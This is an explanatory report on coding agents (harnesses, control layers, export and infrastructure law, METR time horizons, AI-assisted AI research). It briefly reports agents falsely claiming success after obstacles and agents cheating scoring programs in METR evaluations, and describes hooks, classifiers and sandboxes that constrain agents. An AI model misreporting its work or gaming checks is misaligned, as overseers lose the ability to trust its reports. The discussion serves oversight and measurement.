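# Autonomous Software-Development Agents as a National-Security Asset, and Who Controls Them

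## What are software-development agents, and what is a national-security asset?

A software-development agent is an AI system that takes a goal for a piece of software, plans the work, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it meets the goal or stops. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, write new features and tests for them, and translate old software into another programming language. Claude Code, from the American company Anthropic, and Codex, from its competitor OpenAI, are two widely used examples.

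Some governments, companies and analysts now treat the most capable AI systems, including these agents, as a matter of national security. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes advanced AI as having crossed a threshold from commercial software to "strategic national assets". Whether that description fits software agents depends partly on facts about the agents, such as who can stop one while it works, and partly on what a government commits to when it calls something an asset.

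### From code completion to agents

Programmers have had machine help with typing for at least thirty years. eu-LISA's *Generative AI in Software Development*, a 2026 report from the EU agency that runs large IT systems for justice and home affairs, begins its history with Microsoft's IntelliSense, which used the grammar of a programming language to suggest how a line might end. In 2020 IntelliCode Compose did a similar job with a neural network trained on 1.2 billion lines of source code. Code-completion tools like these propose the next words or lines, and the programmer accepts them or keeps typing. A chatbot such as ChatGPT allows a longer exchange, in which the programmer describes a problem in plain English and gets back code with an explanation. The programmer still has to paste the code into the right file, run it, and copy any error message back into the chat.

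An agent does the pasting and running too. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub have adopted such tools, defines a coding agent as a large language model "running in a loop with tool access that aims to complete a given goal". The model only produces text. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names an operation, such as "read this file" or "run this command", and another program has to carry it out.

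That other program is the harness, which gives the model its tools, memory and permissions. The model consists of its weights, the trained numbers, and anyone who holds them can run it. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, and the models inside them are separate products. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for the term: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that reach an outside environment; active choice of what goes into the model's context window (the limited text it can take in at once); and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. Without the loop, the system is a generator that answers once, and without the control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported. Engineers also use "harness" for the test rigs that score models on benchmarks, but those rigs measure the work after it is done,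 while an agent's harness acts during it.

### One bug fix, from request to merge

A programmer at a bank finds that yesterday's change has broken the payment tests. She opens an agent in the bank's code directory and types "fix the failing tests". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the same request as its example. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes what passes between the harness and the model.

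Along with the programmer's four words, the harness, Codex, sends standing instructions, a list of available tools, the current directory, and a description of the sandbox, the restricted part of the machine where commands may run. The bank could stop the job at this point by banning agents, or restrict it with organisation-wide settings. If the bank does nothing, the harness maker's defaults apply. When the request goes to OpenAI's own servers, OpenAI also supplies the system message, which takes priority over anything the bank or the programmer has written.

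In the next step, the model call, the harness sends the whole bundle to an endpoint, the network address of a server that runs the model. The server is usually in a data centre that belongs to the model company or a cloud host. More outsiders can intervene here than at any other step. The model company can refuse the request, pass it to a weaker model or close the account. The cloud host can cut off the machines, and a government with jurisdiction can order either company to act. Two of these powers affected users within days of each other in June 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that Anthropic apologised for silently limiting its Fable 5 model's answers to users it suspected of trying to replicate the technology. Two days later the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic, which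 could not screen users by nationality, disabled both models worldwide.

The model call also exposes the bank's source code to whoever runs the server. eu-LISA warns that providers may store logs containing snippets of code and prompts, even for customers who have opted out of training. Some customers therefore buy "zero data retention", which Codex supports by resending the entire conversation with every call so that the server doesn't have to store it. This reduces the model company's ability to monitor the bank, but the company can still refuse the bank's requests. The bank cannot see the model's full reasoning, because Codex receives only a summary and an encrypted copy that OpenAI's server can decrypt.

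The model's first reply is a tool call to run the test suite. It then makes further calls to read the error output, search for the relevant source files, open them, and request an edit. The harness decides whether to carry out each call. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes tool permissions that range from free use, through case-by-case approval, to an outright ban. The bank can also attach a hook, a program of its own that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop. According to *YUL* (2026), a hook can block a tool call, in which case the model receives the hook's message instead of a result and may try again. For example, a hook could block every edit to the code that moves money.

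Human approval at this step has become rarer. Claude Code's earlier practice was to ask the user, but in current versions, terminal sessions start in a mode where a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, found four layers of control in Codex: written rules, hooks, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Claude Code also has such a sandbox, but the user has to switch it on. Codex's sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex provides, but Bolin notes that outside tools added by a customer must enforce their own limits.

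After the edit, the harness runs the tests again and appends the output to the conversation. If a test still fails, it calls the model again, and the cycle continues until a reply contains no tool call. One request can involve hundreds of calls, and each gives the model company another chance to refuse. If access ends, the job stops, even if it is nine-tenths done. The programmer can halt the job with a key press and roll back the agent's file edits, though Anthropic points out that this cannot undo changes to a remote database. During long jobs, the context window fills and the harness compresses the history, which can drop instructions from early in the conversation. A rule typed into the conversation is therefore weaker protection than a hook.

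When the agent stops, it reports that the tests pass. Macedo describes agents that meet an obstacle and falsely report success, so the bank has good reason to run the tests itself. The programmer then reads the changed lines and, if satisfied, proposes merging them into the shared copy of the code from which the bank builds its systems.

In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) separate doing the work from the authority to accept the remaining risk, and argue that doing the work never confers that authority by itself. Many teams name owners for parts of the code and require their approval before a merge or release. The number of approvals can be misleading, because five approvers may all report to one manager who can overrule them. A compliance officer has a real veto if nobody can normally waive the need for their consent. A bank's regulator could insist on such a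 veto or ask for the records afterwards. Claude Code keeps such records by writing every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine.

### Three layers of control

Decisions made before the programmer arrived partly governed this bug fix. Someone had trained the model, chosen what it would refuse, and decided which customers could have it. Control of development is power over who trains which models and who may receive them, and the bank has almost none of it.

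Control of execution is power over where an agent runs, what it is allowed to access, and whether anyone can switch it off. In the bank's case, the model company and cloud host controlled the endpoint, the harness maker set the defaults, and the bank controlled the settings, the hooks and the machine. Anthropic and OpenAI each make both a model and a harness, so each fills two of these roles.

Control of oversight is the power to inspect, test and audit agents and to hold someone answerable for them. At the bank, this power came from the log file, the review and the merge approval. Oversight can also begin before a model is released. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access to AI*, the US Commerce Department's Centre for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026, including some of models not yet available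 to the public. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme.

One party can easily hold some of these powers without the others. A bank can inspect every line of code an agent writes but have no say over whether the model will be available tomorrow, and a government that tested the model thoroughly before release may know nothing about what agents do inside the bank.

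### Hosted access and open weights

Who holds each layer depends heavily on where the weights are. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's machines and the customer sends requests to them, as the bank did. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) lists three such releases within about three weeks of April 2026: Google's Gemma 4 and two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek's V4.

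| Arrangement | Who can withhold a model | Who can halt a running job | Who can see the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Model company, for current and future models | Model company, cloud host, user's organisation | User's organisation; model company, within its retention terms |
| Open weights on rented machines | Developer, for future models only | Cloud host, user's organisation | User's organisation; cloud host, within its contract |
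| Open weights on the user's own machines | Developer, for future models only | User's organisation | User's organisation |

A government can gain control over an agent by giving orders to a company or person within its reach. It has fewer such parties to order when the model's weights are public, because once thousands of people have a copy, no company can recall the model, refuse a suspicious request or report what users do with it. Users become more independent of the developer but must pay for their own hardware, staff and safeguards. They still depend on someone else for the next version unless they can train one themselves.

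An open harness differs from an open model. OpenAI publishes the source code of the Codex command-line program, but this does not give users the weights of the OpenAI models it normally calls. It does make switching models easier. Bolin explains that users can point Codex at any endpoint that follows the same interface, so replacing the supplier may only require changing a line in a settings file, though the new model may not fix bugs as well.

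Some arrangements fall between hosted and open. Tabnine, one of the older coding assistants, sells models that run on the customer's premises, so the source code stays there. In such cases, who can shut the model off depends mostly on the contract and the installation, not on whether the product is labeled "hosted" or "open".

### Four meanings of "national-security asset"

"National-security asset" is not a legal category. The two nearest US statutes don't use the phrase, and calling a product a national-security asset gives an official no power to license, seize or protect it. People who use the phrase tend to mean one of four things, and each calls for a different policy.

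People who call these agents a national-security asset may mean a capability that would make a state's armed forces, spies or cyber defenders better at their work. The White House seems to have had this sense in mind in June 2026, when it described AI as "among the most transformative technologies to national security" in a memorandum quoted by R&D World. The natural response to such a capability is to buy it, fund it and train people to use it. An asset in this sense need not be scarce, and every state might have it.

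Others use "national-security asset" to mean a supply that the country depends on. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, writes that as AI takes over software development, control over the conditions of its production becomes a question of technological sovereignty for Germany and Europe. The worry is that the supply could be interrupted, and it applies to a mediocre product as much as to a brilliant one if enough work depends on it. A government with this worry looks for second suppliers or builds its own agents.

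A third meaning is an item whose export the state controls. The concern is who else obtains it, so the state grants or refuses export licences. Some people also use the term for infrastructure that the state should protect from breakdown or enemy attack.

These purposes can conflict. A licence rule that keeps a capability from a rival also makes its supply less dependable for an ally, as foreign users of Fable 5 discovered. So showing that agents are an asset in one sense does not show that they are an asset in the others. Only the last two meanings have a closely related US statute.

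### The two nearest legal tests

The U.S. Code sets the test for critical infrastructure in *Critical infrastructures protection* (42 U.S.C. § 5195c), which Congress passed in October 2001 as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. It covers physical and virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on the country's security, its economic security, or the health or safety of its people, whether on one of these or on several at once. A useful system therefore qualifies only if its failure would do that much harm.

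The label "critical infrastructure" has less legal force than it suggests. The section declares a policy that disruptions should be rare, brief and manageable, asks for a partnership between government and private bodies, and sets up a centre to model how infrastructure fails, but it gives officials no power to command an owner. The term is also loosely defined. Auburn (2025), in an issue brief, argues that the United States has broadened its use of the term over thirty years until it no longer helps anyone set priorities. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* still listed defining and identifying such infrastructure among four areas of enduring concern.

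For exports, the test comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4817). The President must lead a regular interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and do not already fall under certain clauses of the definition of "critical technologies" in the law on foreign investment. The section does not define "essential", but it tells officials to consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. The process must include a public comment period.

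Identification requires the Secretary of Commerce to set appropriate controls. At a minimum, the Secretary must require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, with some exceptions. For example, the Secretary need not require a licence when an American company sells or licenses a finished item that it generally makes available to its customers. Unlike earlier export-control statutes, the Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

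Passing one test is little evidence of passing the other. Congress named water among the sectors on which the country depends, and a city's waterworks can be critical infrastructure without containing any technology that the US government would want to license. A laboratory technique might be essential to national security, and worth keeping from a rival, long before any hospital or power station depends on it.

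## How fast are the agents improving?

Arguments for treating software-development agents as strategic usually include a forecast that an agent that can do a day's programming now will soon do a month's. Most of these forecasts go back to one chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available" for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Agents have improved very quickly on METR's own tasks, but it is less clear how much of this improvement carries over to ordinary software work. That seems to depend a lot on how often the agent has to be right.

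### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring a model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. If METR has no usable human time, someone estimates the length. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, the shortest of which take a person a few seconds.

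METR then puts a model in a harness and has it attempt each task several times, with every attempt scored as a pass or a fail. To these results it fits a curve for the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a human t hours:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting procedure estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

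For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is only a little over one hour. These figures imply a shallow curve, with a β of roughly 0.6, and that Opus 4.6 would finish about a third of 40-hour tasks, although METR had no tasks that long to test it on.

The horizon describes how hard a task is. People often misread it as the time an agent can work alone, a reading METR (2026) rejects in a January note on the measure's limits. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A long list of short jobs doesn't count as a long task. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems are still a one-hour task, done a thousand times.

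The 50% success rate that defines an agent's time horizon is an average across tasks, and its chance of success on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer whose work resembles the tasks the agent always failed would gain little from running it again.

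### From four minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
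| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from the January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1, in which METR (2026) re-scored 14 models on the enlarged suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the Opus 4.6 interval. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours. By early March, she thought her software forecasts were "much too conservative".

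The January figures for recent models are somewhat too high. METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction. A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the fastest rate METR has estimated, so the error had little effect on the trend.

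### Four doubling times and a worked example

If the horizon grows exponentially, then after a time t it is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/T)

where H0 is the horizon at the start and T is the doubling time. How far ahead a given task length lies depends heavily on T, and published values of T differ by a factor of two.

Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching 40 hours, a working week, would require a 3.33-fold increase, or 1.74 doublings.

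| Doubling time | Basis | Time from 12 to 40 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 5 months | July 2026 |
| about 4 months | Figure in common use in 2026 | 7 months | September 2026 |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 7.5 months | September 2026 |
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 11 months | January 2027 |

The two middle rows are nearly the same estimate, since 131 days is 4.3 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, attributes the four-month figure to METR's original plot, but Kwa and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up from 2024.

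The 89-day figure is the most doubtful because it partly reflects a change of tasks. METR's estimate for the period since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite. The new suite raised GPT-5's score by 55% but the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by only 7%, and such uneven changes alter the slope of the trend line. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure but none for the 89-day figure.

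Fithian (2026) gives another reason to doubt the fast rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* refits the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizons of 2023 and 2024 models were mostly in this easier range, so some of their doublings required little improvement in ability.

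Growth stayed fast on harder tasks, though. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, released about a year apart, the time horizon rose from one hour to twelve, doubling every three to four months. That estimate depends on Opus 4.6's very uncertain score, but the score would probably have to be badly inflated for the 196-day doubling time to be right. The best guess for 2025 and early 2026 seems to be a doubling time of about four months.

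### Too few long tasks

At the worked example's faster rates, some model should have passed 40 hours during the summer of 2026. The 1.1 suite could not confirm this, because it has no task longer than 30 hours. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed humans on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

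Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that, to locate a model's limit, METR needs some tasks the model can do and others it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, which made its limit difficult to locate. David Rein of METR wrote about the result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

A few tasks can therefore change a score by a lot. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, and when it left those out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, a handful of public tasks about optimising machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 did very well on these tasks, while Opus 4.5 had often failed them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. Starting the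 worked example from the lower figure delays the 40-hour mark by about two months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and by about five months if it doubles every 196 days.

Outside critics had raised a similar problem earlier. *How to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 fell. It also noted that the topics were public, so a company could train towards them, perhaps unintentionally.

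The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of about four. The longest task times are more likely than others to be overestimates, which inflates the best models' horizons. METR's rough correction would reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found an error in the opposite direction, which is that METR ignores people who tried a task and failed. Counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

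Across these variations, ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10%. This makes sense because an error that scales every task's length by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check for this.

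Agents also cheat, for instance by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs and has several people review them, but someone must still decide how to score runs that cheated. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, different ways of scoring those runs gave three different time horizons, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

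### Other yardsticks

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it can keep rating models after any one test becomes too easy. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. In a data insight from that month, Epoch estimated the trend at 14 points a year since September 2024.

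In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. This agrees with METR's 131 days, but the two figures are not independent, because the rule came from models that METR had already measured. Still, the index kept rising at about the same pace after METR's suite ran out of hard tasks, which is some evidence that general progress did not stall. Progress inside Anthropic may be faster. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's version of the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, a change METR attributes mostly to AI helping with the research.

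SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of coding ability, has fared worse. It gives a model real bug reports from public software projects and runs tests on the proposed fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct fixes. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Because a model can fail on a faulty test or pass by remembering the answer, a buyer can learn almost nothing from small differences between the top models' scores.

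### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can check the answer. METR itself describes them as much "cleaner" than most paid work. It compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and someone who knows the code might need far less time. The bank's programmer from the earlier example works in a codebase with years of history, and part of the job is knowing which odd-looking lines must stay.

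Some large jobs are clean in METR's sense. In July 2026 agents ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. This is impressive, and governments with old systems to modernise will notice it. But a port is an unusually favourable case, because the old program defines what the new one must do and its tests can catch many of the mistakes. One success also doesn't show how often similar attempts would fail, or how much faster agents are getting at such work.

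METR tried to cover messier work in its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers. This works well for code and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but much less well for choosing a research direction.

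The best public evidence on real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely with the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. These are large gains for seven months, but the October success rates put OpenAI's agents below the 3.6-hour horizon that GPT-5 had reached on METR's tasks fourteen months earlier.

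Naam makes the same comparison at 80% reliability and finds a much wider gap. He puts the real-work horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons projected from the Epoch index are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of that gap comes from the projection, because the longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart, four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is only 15 times OpenAI's figure. METR had expected some gap, perhaps as much as tenfold, because specialists who know a project work much faster than METR's contractors.

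Naam also argues the real-work horizon is growing far more slowly than the forecasts assume. OpenAI's figures suggest that the growth rate depends on the success rate required. Fitting METR's curve to the two task lengths in March and again in October gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. A fit to two points is crude, and the 80% figures extend the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data, but the October value is close to Naam's estimate.

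If that pattern is right, agents are getting better at hard tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable on moderate ones. A team that can check the output and discard failures gets most of the benefit of the rising 50% horizon. An agency that wants to run an agent unsupervised on a payment system needs a stricter standard than even the 80% horizon, which allows one failure in five.

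## Do the gains compound?

People who say that software-development agents "compound" may mean one of three things: that the agents' ability grows exponentially, that agents speed up the building of better agents, or that more code leads to more working software. A government that wants to know what an early lead in agents is worth has to judge these claims separately, because the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

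Exponential growth has the best support. Time horizons doubled about every four months in 2025 and early 2026, at least on tasks that a program can score. But the curve doesn't show why ability grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Companies were paying for that growth long before any agent could write useful code, and it could produce an exponential curve without help from agents.

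A feedback loop alone doesn't settle the second claim either. Schieferdecker seems right to call digitalisation recursive, because digital systems increasingly develop other digital systems. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, almost any technology contributes to its own improvement in some way, so the claim depends on how strong that contribution is.

### Anthropic's measurements of its own work

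The most detailed public figures on agents building agents come from Anthropic, which measured its own staff and models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) attributes more than 80% of the code the company merged in May to Claude, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The figure counts lines merged into production, and the true share may be higher because the software that attributes lines to Claude has gaps.

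However, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert the fraction of code an AI writes into a speed-up for engineers. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an Anthropic risk report, also warns that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

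In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Even a perfect index of this kind would not measure how much sooner the work gets done.

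Anthropic's strongest figure comes from a test it repeats with every new model. Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The comparison between models is fair because the task stayed the same. The size of the speed-up is much less meaningful because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as the speed-up of a real training run.

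### Running experiments and choosing them

In that test, someone else had chosen the goal and the score. Humans also picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric in a study Anthropic reports, but the agents had more freedom and designed every experiment themselves. The problem was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers could be recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

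*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) used expert readers instead of the rubric. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions from two unpublished papers by other scientists. The agents did all the engineering, but those scientists rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. The sample is very small, but the results fit METR's November finding that models do worse when a task calls for judgment.

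Anthropic has some evidence that judgment is improving too. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a poor next step, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the human's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's answer better 64% of the time, against 51% for Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. This selection favored the models. On 127 moments when the human's next step was already strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Such models can still help researchers who are making a mistake, but a laboratory could not leave the direction of its research to them.

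If agents were greatly speeding up research, progress should be measurably faster. Anthropic found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's capability index is close to a doubling, so that finding may not hold for long. Naam reads OpenAI's data on its researchers' tasks as evidence against an acceleration, and the nearly flat 80% horizon supports his reading. But a laboratory can discard failed attempts, so the faster-growing 50% horizon matters more for research.

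METR also objects that reassuring accounts tend to treat full automation as the threshold for danger. Research could speed up substantially while people still do part of it.

### When does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems can accelerate progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff or training compute. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because progress can still slow if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

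Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × e × c > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a company needs to train a model of a given ability, and research effort combines people, experiments and AI labour. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The second quantity, c, measures how much ability responds to efficiency. Its value is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last quantity, e, is the proportional rise in research effort that a laboratory gets from a model scoring one point higher. The product of r, c and e therefore exceeds 1 only if e is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

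For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

Nobody has measured e directly, so Cunningham and colleagues infer it from the staff survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies still found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. If the fourfold gain that staff reported is real and accrued over those 16 points, e is ln(4)/16, or about 9%.

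At 9% the loop still amplifies progress. Suppose that a new data centre lets a laboratory train a model one point better than it otherwise could. The better model raises research effort by 9%, which eventually adds about 0.56 points, which in turn adds 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. Each round is smaller than the last, so the process dies away unless the laboratory keeps adding people or chips. Still, more than doubling the effect of every investment would be a large advantage.

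The threshold of 15% is shaky, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much. Keeping the other values fixed and putting in other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect gives quite different answers:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold for e |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training, at frontier scale | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 15% |
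| 3.5 times | The whole training process | 13% |
| 10 times | The whole training process | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% would already be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the most recent eight points, e would be 17%.

There are good reasons to think e is well below 9%, though. Staff probably overstate their gains, and a faster researcher still has to wait for experiments to run. On one estimate, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If people likewise contribute a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort by about 3% a point, which is below every threshold in the table. Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research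 compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than threefold while algorithms improve at the old rate, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

On balance, the loop seems real but still too weak to sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out its becoming self-sustaining in the near future. If it did, software and mathematics might advance much faster while abilities that depend on scarce data or on taste improve at the old pace.

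### From more code to more software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, like the bug fix the bank's programmer submitted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

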